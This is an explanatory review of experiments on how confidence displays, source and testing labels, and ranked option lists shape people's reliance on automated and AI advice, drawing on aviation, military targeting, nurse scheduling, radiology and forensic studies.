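The best evidence for confidence displays comes from trained pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft, a problem Sarter had studied earlier with status and command displays. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

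Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that the aid in that experiment was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high but in only 25% when it was low. Some pilots said they rejected all low-confidence advice, which would have been the correct choice three times out of four. The display is unusually informative, but it is also odd, because if there are only two options, the designer could improve the aid by reversing its low-confidence advice.

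Tatasciore and colleagues tested a less extreme gap in their own experiment. They had 131 undergraduates choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. Weather and other factors changed these values. A system recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. For 67 of them, the system also labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they knew meant 90% and 60% confidence. These percentages matched how often the advice was right at each level.

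The confidence information made no significant difference overall. People who saw it accepted 89% of right advice and rejected 72% of wrong advice, compared with 88% and 73% for those who did not. Nor did it change their average decision time, workload, trust or ratings of how usable the system was. (Showing how the system had scored each vehicle did improve accuracy.)

But participants had not ignored it. Within the group that saw it, behaviour changed from one mission to the next:

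| | "Highly confident" | "Somewhat confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 91% | 87% |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejections) | 64% | 74% |
| Time for a correct decision | 10.3 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Workload, rated from 1 to 10 | 4.18 | 4.47 |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.80 | 1.87 |

All of these differences are significant except the last. *d′* measures how well people tell right advice from wrong advice, however willing they are to accept advice in general. The formula is

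*d′* = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With high confidence, people accepted 91% of right advice and 36% of wrong advice, so *d′* is about 1.34 − (−0.36) = 1.70. With low confidence, they accepted 87% and 26%, which gives 1.13 − (−0.64) = 1.77. (The table has slightly higher values because Tatasciore and colleagues calculated *d′* for each person and then averaged.)

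Low confidence therefore made people less willing to accept any advice, right or wrong. They caught more errors but also rejected more good recommendations, and taking extra time did not make them significantly better at telling the two apart. It was still sensible to be warier at 60% confidence than at 90%, but this meant people were worst at catching errors when the system was highly confident. Only 5 in every 50 highly confident recommendations were wrong here, but more would be if the system were overconfident.

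### Numbers, bands and words

A percentage preserves the most detail. Colours and categories are quicker to read but hide differences. If amber covers everything from 60% to 90%, cases at 61% and 89% look alike, while cases at 89% and 91% look very different. Words leave more room for interpretation, so Tatasciore and colleagues taught participants what "somewhat" and "highly" meant.

No single format seems to work best everywhere. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which an aid helped people judge whether an image had more blue or orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved how people used it. In a skin cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues, however, people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the system showed its uncertainty as a frequency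 (such as "9 out of 10").

Professionals can misread a display that looks simple to its designers. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of staffing needs with 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. A line showed the forecast, and a shaded band around it showed the range of likely values, so a wider band meant more uncertainty. An information button explained the band.

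Rollwagen and colleagues asked participants to pick out particular days and scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means choosing exactly the right days. Participants averaged 0.94 when asked which days needed action, but only 0.38 when asked where the forecast was most certain and 0.31 when asked where it was least certain. The uncertainty band also lowered their confidence in their own decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, but did not significantly change their performance. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest change in performance, but their misreading of the forecast's certainty is hard to dismiss.

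### How people read a language model's confidence

A language model's wording conveys confidence even when the screen shows no number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, using only the question and the model's explanation. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, answered between 50% and 63% of the chosen questions correctly.

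People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations of three lengths that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations were no more likely to accompany a right answer. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, readers estimated accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most participants knew little about the topics of the harder questions, so they had to rely on the explanations. An expert would have other evidence, but would also have less reason to consult the model on an easy question.

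The wording of a hedge may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. A model that adds the same hedge to every answer has the same problem as the constant 60%, because the hedge does not help a reader choose what to check.

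Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed information about uncertainty would help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a third saw a figure for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

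None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays made people less confident in their own answers without changing how often they agreed, and the step-by-step figures also led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer links to check the answer. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail, because the researchers also calculated uncertainty differently for each display. The word shading used raw scores for how likely the model was to produce each word, so a word could score high even when the medical information was wrong.

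A confidence figure can also influence people when it contains no information. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. The researchers balanced the claims so that the verdicts were right half the time, whether the AI's certainty was above or below 50%. People still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. They could not have known that the figure was uninformative, and relying on it would have been reasonable with a better system. They told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, using 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones, and they most often reported basing their decisions on the documents provided with each claim.

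Some of the certainty figures were also hard to interpret. One verdict was "False" with 31% certainty, which would mean the claim was probably true if true and false were the only options.

People do not always follow confidence figures. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

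### When a confidence display helps

A simple model explains many of these mixed results. Suppose a system is highly confident in half of cases and less confident in the other half, and is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. In each case, the decision-maker either follows the advice or uses their own judgement, which is equally accurate in both groups. The table shows the best accuracy they can achieve.

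| Person's accuracy alone | Without a confidence display | With a confidence display |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 75% (always follow) | 75% (always follow) |
| 70% | 75% (always follow) | 80% (follow only high confidence) |
| 85% | 85% (never follow) | 87.5% (follow only high confidence) |
| 95% | 95% (never follow) | 95% (never follow) |

The display helps only the people in the middle two rows, because only they should follow the advice when the system's confidence is high and use their own judgment when it is low. Someone who is right 55% of the time should follow the advice even when confidence is low, since the system is still right in 60% of those cases. If the system were right 75% of the time in every case, an accurate display wouldn't help anyone.

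A confidence display also helps only if the person remains accurate on cases where the system is less reliable. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time overall, but 85% on the cases where the system is confident and 55% on the rest, perhaps because fog obscures the image that both rely on. Following the system's advice is then best in every case, so the display adds nothing. For the same reason, a confidence figure is more useful to a doctor who has examined the patient than to one who sees only the data the model used.

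The model may also explain why confidence information had so little effect in the uninhabited-vehicle experiment. Participants chose the right vehicle in 82% to 84% of practice missions without advice. If they had followed all highly confident advice and otherwise matched their practice accuracy, they would have been right in about 86% or 87% of missions, so there was little room to improve. Their actual hit and correct-rejection rates imply about 85% accuracy, compared with 84% for the group without confidence information. In McGuirl and Sarter's experiment, by contrast, low-confidence advice was wrong three-quarters of the time, so even a pilot with no other information had good reason to reject it.

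People can sometimes do more than accept or reject advice. A doctor who sees that the system is only 60% confident can order another blood test or ask a colleague, and can spend less time on cases where its confidence is high. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that this may be why graded alarms helped in experiments where people had a second task at the same time, while their own participants had only one task. An operator who has a few seconds and the same radar picture as the system has no such options, and low confidence may only make them hesitate.

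## Saying where the advice comes from and how well it was tested

Labels such as "AI system", "human analyst", "fully tested" and "still in trials" describe the adviser, whereas a confidence figure describes one piece of advice. Two officers can see the same photograph captioned "enemy" and decide differently because one is told that the caption came from an algorithm and the other that it came from a colleague.

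This isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose an officer sees a blurred aircraft and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is hostile. An adviser then says "enemy". If the adviser is right in a share *r* of cases, for hostile and friendly aircraft alike, then by Bayes' rule

odds of hostile after the advice = odds before the advice × *r* / (1 − *r*).

The odds of "enemy" before the advice are 3 to 7. If an adviser who is right 90% of the time says "enemy", the odds are multiplied by 9, which raises the probability to 79%. The same advice from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 39%. An officer who picks the likelier answer should accept "enemy" from the first adviser and reject it from the second. A label such as "extensively tested" gives the officer a reason to believe that *r* is high, so it can rationally change the decision even when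 the advice is identical.

Labels can also affect how people respond to advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. An officer may expect more or less blame for following a machine's mistaken advice than for following a colleague's. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers will be less careful if they can blame their technology when things go wrong. Other officers may object to a machine helping to choose whom to kill. An experiment that changes only the label measures all these effects together.

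### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied labels describing both where advice came from and how well it had been tested. Their sample was 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Russia and China. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

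In eight of the nine conditions, participants gave a first answer in each round, read the advice, and then kept or changed their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that this adviser either "has undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was "still undergoing testing". The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. In the ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

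The experimenters randomised accuracy separately from the label, so a "tested" adviser was wrong as often as an untested one. Trusting the label was reasonable, but in this experiment it could not help participants pick out the right advice.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so it contradicted the first answer only about half the time. When it did, people may have switched to the advised answer in nearly half of cases.

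The "tested" label raised the rate of changed answers by 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 for the human analyst. People followed the human more often than the algorithm when the adviser had been tested, but less often when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a human who is still learning. But the label had almost the same effect for both sources, so these differences must have been very small.

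The label's effect varied with people's trust in AI and their skill at the task. Describing the algorithm as tested had a substantial effect on participants whose general trust in AI was above the median, but hardly any on those below it. Participants with the best practice scores changed their answers about 20% of the time for a tested algorithm and 16% for one still in testing, whereas those with low scores responded to both about equally. This makes sense, because people who can do the task themselves have an alternative to the advice and so have more reason to ask how good it is.

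On average, participants barely did better than guessing. They got 2.65 answers right in the five practice rounds, which had no time limit and nothing hidden, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone at that level has good reason to follow an adviser that has passed extensive tests, so frequent switching is not in itself automation bias.

This also complicates Horowitz and Kahn's main conclusion, which is about knowledge of AI. They estimate that people with the least background in AI changed their answers 20% of the time on its advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a shift from aversion to over-reliance and then to better judgement. However, these rates include changes towards both right and wrong answers, so 16% is not necessarily better than 25%. Their accuracy figures are stronger evidence.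 Among people who did badly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets recruited through a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The table shows how often people in each group changed their answers.

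| Label | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still undergoing testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The testing label nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers, a significant effect, but had almost no effect on the public. The source of the advice had no significant effect on either group.

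The percentages in this table match the overall averages in the study's text, which are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. But the study's summary tables give averages about twice as high, at 14% for cadets (across 2,072 rounds with advice) and 23% for the public (across 6,254 rounds). Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the contrast between the groups is safer to quote than any single percentage.

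That contrast seems to be more than chance. The testing label raised switching by 3.9 percentage points among cadets and 0.3 among the public, a difference of 3.6 points. If the round counts in the summary tables are the right denominators, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 6 points. (This calculation ignores the fact that each person answered several rounds, which would widen the interval.)

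Kahn and colleagues think military education may have taught cadets to look for evidence that a system works, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and in the earlier survey the people with the best practice scores were also the ones who distinguished between tested and untested algorithms. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72% male and answered in 2025, while the public sample was 43% male, came from nine countries and answered in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar.

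Kahn and colleagues found that cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public after accounting for some of these differences. They adjusted for practice score, age, sex, and background and attitudes to AI. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong and participants could have checked its advice against the picture, they estimate that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. They also report lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right.

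The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI much more often than they followed wrong advice. It found this "algorithm aversion" in 44% of rounds for cadets and 45% for the public, but these figures are probably far too high. The cadets' figure equals 229 rejections in 516 rounds. The AI's advice was correct in only about half of those rounds (258), so the cadets would have had to reject nearly all the correct advice.

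A likelier explanation is that the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of the 258 rounds required no change. That would leave about 30 real rejections. The true number could be higher, because the time limit and hidden features probably made first answers less accurate. Even so, the study doesn't provide good evidence that aversion was more common than automation bias.

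### Accuracy as success or as error

A designer who mentions only "extensive testing" leaves out how well the system did. The designer could instead give the result, as either "right in 98% of tests" or "wrong in 2% of tests". These differ only in framing, and the choice between them had no significant effect in Li and colleagues' small driving-simulator experiment.

The wording might matter more when someone compares two systems. The same improvement sounds slight when described as a rise from 98% to 99% right, but sounds like halving the mistakes when described as a fall from 2% to 1% wrong. The error rates also make it easier for an official who expects 5,000 recommendations to see that errors would fall from 100 to 50. A designer could show both the accuracy and error rates.

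The official can't tell from either version which mistakes the system makes. Of every hundred aircraft, one system might mistake two friendly ones for enemies and another might mistake two enemies for friends. Both have the same overall accuracy, but an air-defence crew would want to treat the two systems' advice very differently.

### Approving strikes on human or AI intelligence

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the largest study of source labels with military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of the interface and functions of an AI decision support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a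 strike would cause high collateral damage.

The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was largest when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

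The result matters because many legal and ethical scholars assume that officers will defer to a targeting system so much that their approval becomes a formality. Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, treated this as an open question. Officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because of AI's limits and doubts about who would answer for its errors. In these experiments, the preference for human assessments was stronger.

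The effect of the added detail also suggests that participants had no fixed objection to AI. Some may have treated "AI" as a sign that they could not tell what lay behind a recommendation, and relaxed once they could. (How explanations change reliance is a separate question, since they can reassure people about bad advice as well as good.)

### Why fewer approvals are not necessarily better decisions

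Whether lower approval of AI-recommended strikes is a sign of sound human judgement depends on which strikes people refused. In the invented example below, officers see 100 recommendations, of which 70 are sound and 30 are not. They approve 81 when the recommendations carry a human analyst's name and 68 when the same recommendations carry an AI label, but those 68 could include different mixes of sound and unsound recommendations.

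| Invented figures | Human label | AI label, officers check more carefully | AI label, officers refuse more of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound strikes approved | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| Unsound strikes approved | 18 | 8 | 15 |
| Total approved | 81 | 68 | 68 |

Officers who check more carefully lose 3 sound strikes and avoid 10 unsound ones, which is clearly an improvement. Officers who simply refuse more strikes of every kind lose 10 sound ones and avoid only 3 unsound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse an unsound strike is than a missed sound one. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from it whether the officers' judgement has improved.

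The gap's disappearance is ambiguous for the same reason. More detail might help officers recognise sound AI recommendations they had been rejecting, or persuade them to approve bad ones. According to the abstract, explanatory features promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which favours the first possibility, but those evaluations were not necessarily more accurate.

Accuracy is also hard to define for these decisions, unlike in the aircraft task, where the experimenters knew which aircraft were hostile. International humanitarian law prohibits strikes whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it leaves commanders wide discretion in weighing the two, so two conscientious officers can agree on every fact about a proposed strike and still disagree about whether to approve it.

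### Wartime pace

Even with a faithful copy of the software, a survey cannot reproduce the conditions in which officers use it. Participants may answer as they think a responsible officer should. They have no commander waiting for the next target and no friends under fire. They also have not approved dozens of recommendations that day without learning of a mistake, an experience that might make them less cautious.

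Reports from Gaza suggest that real use might be very different. Fortune (2024) reported that intelligence officers said they spent only seconds verifying targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people as suspected militants. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such quick checks are probably wrong, and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. On either account, superiors' instructions could matter more than an officer's own feelings about algorithms.

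The number of recommendations also matters, because officers who distrust an AI system can still approve far more strikes overall if it suggests enough targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 a day. If officers distrusted the AI and refused half of its targets, they would still approve 25 a day, or as many in four days as the human process finds in a year.

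### Physicians and chest X-rays

*Do as AI Say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) examined both what physicians think of advice and what they do with it. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine diagnosed patients from chest X-rays. They received diagnostic advice, some of it wrong, and rated its quality. Human experts had written all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI system.

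Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, while the other physicians, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, did not. But in both groups, wrong advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate, regardless of how it was labeled.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI therefore did not reliably protect them from its mistakes, though their ratings alone might have suggested that they would catch more of them. Labeling wrong advice as human did not make it safe either. If a hospital replaced "AI system" with a doctor's name, its radiologists might think better of the advice, but they would still need a way to notice when it was wrong.

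### Why some studies find automation bias and others aversion

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reached almost the opposite conclusion from *Black Box Warfare*. Participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians using uncertain visual evidence and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its assessment. Its disagreements were random, but participants reversed their decision in most of those cases and did worse as a result.

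Part of the conflict comes from what each study compares. Suppose that 15% of officers misidentify an aircraft on their own, 30% do so after wrong advice labelled as AI, and 40% do so after the same advice labelled as human. A researcher who compares the AI group with the unaided group will find automation bias, while one who compares the two labels will find that officers trust AI less than people and may report aversion. Both findings would be correct. *Black Box Warfare* compared AI with human sources, while Holbrook and colleagues compared different kinds of robot and measured how often people gave way to them. Israeli officers could prefer intelligence from human sources and still follow an AI system's wrong advice too often.

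The available choices also differ. An officer who refuses a strike leaves things as they are, so any doubt about the source favours refusal. The aircraft task had no such cautious option, because mistaking an enemy aircraft for a friendly one could be as dangerous as the reverse. A fall in approvals may therefore reflect a general preference for waiting when evidence seems weak, but a changed identification is harder to explain that way.

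People also need evidence or knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made the visual evidence uncertain, and members of the public in the aircraft survey were close to guessing. When people are this unsure, even a weak adviser can seem better than their own judgement. Cadets were better at recognising the aircraft and gave way to the advice less often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues were experts, and wrong advice still worsened their diagnoses.

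High stakes are a less convincing explanation. Shereshevsky points to research suggesting that people become reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high, and the greater aversion when collateral damage was high fits this. But the participants who often deferred to a robot were also deciding whether to kill someone, though in a simulation. It may matter more whether people see a reminder of the stakes when they decide, such as an estimate of civilian deaths.

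To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need to give officers right and wrong strike recommendations under both labels, at low and high collateral damage, and include a group who decide without advice. Horowitz and Kahn's design comes closest, because it varied both the source of the advice and whether it was right. But participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider their first answer, so we can't tell from the experiment how often people would have changed their minds without advice.

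## Ranked lists, scores and cut-offs

When a system offers several options, its designer has to choose which options can appear, in what order, and where the list stops. For example, a model might give a hypothetical patient with chest pain a 41% probability of a strained muscle, 39% of a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 9% of pneumonia, 6% of a heart attack and 5% of something else.

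The list can't include a torn aorta, however long it is, if the developers never trained the model to recognise one. Sorting by probability puts the muscle strain first, while sorting alphabetically puts the heart attack first. A list that stops after one entry, or at a cut-off of 40%, leaves out the embolism, which is almost as likely as the strain and far more dangerous.

### How 41% and 39% become "first" and "second"

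A ranked list hides how much more likely one option is than the next. A doctor would see "1. Muscle strain, 2. Pulmonary embolism" whether the probabilities were 90% and 4% or nearly equal, and may assume that the first is much more likely even when it isn't. Printing the probabilities would correct this, provided they are accurate.

The order of a list can also affect a doctor's choice even when the list shows each option's probability. A doctor in a hurry may give the top entry more attention, or may stop reading once something fits. Suppose the doctor checks the options from the top and accepts the first that seems to fit. The right diagnosis always seems to fit, and each wrong one does so 30% of the time. If muscle strain is listed first, the doctor accepts it in 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.3 = 59% of cases. The doctor considers the embolism, listed second, only if the strain doesn't seem to fit,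 and so accepts it in 0.7 × (0.39 + 0.20 × 0.3) = 32% of cases.

| | Probability | Accepted if listed first | Accepted if listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 41% | 59% | 33% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 39% | 57% | 32% |

The two conditions differ by only 2 points in probability but by 27 points in how often the doctor diagnoses them, and swapping their order in the list would reverse that gap. The swap would hardly change how often the doctor is right, but it would change which patients are misdiagnosed. When the strain is listed first, the doctor mistakes 30% of embolisms for a strain. When the embolism is first, the doctor catches every embolism, but 30% of the people with strained muscles get tests they don't need. Sorting by probability therefore isn't neutral when one mistake is much worse than the other.

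### Radiologists with a ranked list

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of a ranked list with doctors. In the study, 101 US radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 real patients, giving 2,020 assessments. They read a short description of each patient, looked at one or two scans, and typed a diagnosis in their own words. A control group of 24 worked without AI, while three other groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older model. One group saw a single answer with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

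| | Single answer | Ranked list of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Accuracy compared with control, in points (95% interval) | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Wrong advice followed, explanation also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, explanation correct | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Model's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list | 80% |
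| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |

Only the reasoning group did significantly better than the control group. It also beat the ranked-list group by 9.7 points and the single-answer group by 7.2. For the ranked list, "followed" means the radiologist gave the list's first diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, while the list encouraged them to accept its first diagnosis even when it was wrong. They suggest that five named diagnoses can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others.

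### Worse format or worse advice?

The groups received different advice as well as different formats, because asking GPT-4 for a list changed its answers. Its first choice was right in 13 of the 20 cases when it gave a list and in 16 when it reasoned step by step.

A rough calculation suggests that weaker advice could account for more than half of the 9.7-point accuracy gap between the list group and the reasoning group, and perhaps for all of it. When the list's first choice was right, between 75% and 88% of radiologists gave that answer, depending on whether its explanation was also correct. When the first choice was wrong, at least 63% repeated it, so at most 37% were right. At these rates, the list group's accuracy would have been between 6 and 13 points higher if the first choice had been right in 16 cases instead of 13.

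The rates of following wrong advice aren't directly comparable either. They come from seven wrong first choices on the lists, five wrong single answers and four wrong diagnoses with reasoning, so the groups saw different mistakes. Any match with the model also counted as following it, including errors that a radiologist would have made alone. Still, 63% to 80% is so far above 25% to 31% that the format seems likely to have had some effect.

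Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and reasoning still did better than both other formats. But by default they counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. If they did the same in this analysis, they did not adjust for the list's weaker first choices.

The researchers also compared the groups on only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. In these cases, the ranked-list group scored 95.8%, the reasoning group 94.0%, the single-answer group 89.6% and the control group 77.6%. Given the group sizes, these percentages are consistent with a subset of just eight of the 20 cases, and the high scores mean the advice was almost certainly right in all eight. The list therefore did as well as reasoning when the advice was right, but the comparison does not test what happens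 when both formats contain the same mistake.

The list and the reasoning differed in length by only 20 words on average, so length is less of a problem when comparing them. The single answer was less than a third as long as either, so its users had less to check.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of order, because no group saw the same five diagnoses shuffled. The right diagnosis was first in 13 cases, second in three and missing in four. The last three entries were never right, so they only gave radiologists more to read. GPT-4 did not calculate probabilities to rank the diagnoses, so even the difference between first and second place had no definite meaning.

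### Experiments that changed the order

The clearest evidence on the effect of list position comes from forensic work. When police search a fingerprint database, the software returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, slipped thousands of altered lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers placed first, last or close to either end.

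A print's position in the list affected the examiners' decisions, especially when they spent little time on a comparison. When they wrongly declared a match, they more often chose a print near the top, even if the right one was further down. The match scores beside the prints had no effect. This suggests that order mattered more because it affected where examiners looked and when they stopped than because they believed the top print was likelier to match, since the scores should have encouraged that belief too.

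A higher rank and score don't always seem to make people more likely to choose an option. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a photograph of a robber and three possible matches from a supposed facial recognition system. The first face always had a confidence score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, but the researchers assigned the faces to these positions at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the first face as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the second (3.6) or third (3.2). Yet those who picked someone chose the three faces about equally often (34.5%, 31.8% and 33.6%).

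The two results may be compatible. Participants in the face experiment had to rate every candidate before choosing, whereas fingerprint examiners, who had a longer list and many other cases, could stop at the first one. Inattention may also have hidden an effect in the face experiment, since only 21 of its 149 participants passed the attention check.

Gibb and Riemen, whom Stewart and Kukucka cite, propose shuffling fingerprint lists and hiding the scores. That would remove the bias toward the first candidate, but it would also discard useful information, because most true matches are ranked first. Requiring examiners to record a judgement on each candidate might keep the ranking and still prevent them from stopping early, though it would take longer.

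The closest test for military decisions is a simulated battle by Rovira and colleagues, described in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007). Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. Some saw an unranked list of possible pairings with facts such as the distance between units. Others saw all the pairings ranked by priority, only the top three, or only the best one.

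When the advice was right, it improved accuracy, and shorter ranked lists helped more. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three ranked forms but not with the unranked list. Even the full ranked list reduced accuracy, although it contained every pairing, including the right one. The drop was larger when the system was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people had more reason to rely on it.

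This is strong evidence against assuming that a full list protects people from a bad top-ranked option. It is weaker evidence about the effect of position alone, because a ranking, like an instruction, also conveys the system's judgement of which option is best, and people may have followed that judgement wherever it appeared on the screen.

There is little direct evidence on how the order of clinical options affects doctors' choices. In *Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence*, a survey of Italian physicians, respondents agreed most with the first of ChatGPT's three diagnoses, but that was also the correct one. They agreed more with the third than with the second, so their agreement didn't simply follow the order of the list. The field lacks an experiment that gives doctors the same diagnoses, with the same explanations, in different orders.

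In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a military commander to consider. Here too, nobody seems to have tested whether officers favour whichever plan is listed first.

### When the right answer is missing

Leaving an option off a list can do harm, regardless of how the rest are ordered. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) had 90 medical students in Berlin diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group received an alphabetical list of 17 possible diagnoses. The list omitted the correct diagnosis for half of the patients, and the researchers had warned the students that this could happen.

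Students were right 75% of the time when the list contained the correct diagnosis and 43% when it didn't, compared with 49% for students without a list. The drop from 49% to 43% was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a list improves overall accuracy if it contains the correct diagnosis more than about 19% of the time, because 0.19 × 75 + 0.81 × 43 is about 49.

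A bigger worry is that the list raised students' confidence by about 10 points on a scale from 10 to 100, whether or not it contained the right diagnosis. A student who is wrong and more confident may be slower to ask for help.

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* that experienced doctors may likewise become more confident in a diagnosis when they see it among the suggestions. In their first experiment, 194 family doctors in England gave an initial diagnosis and then learned more about the patient. They changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases when they had also seen an alphabetical list of suggestions and in 47% when they had not, but the difference was not significant.

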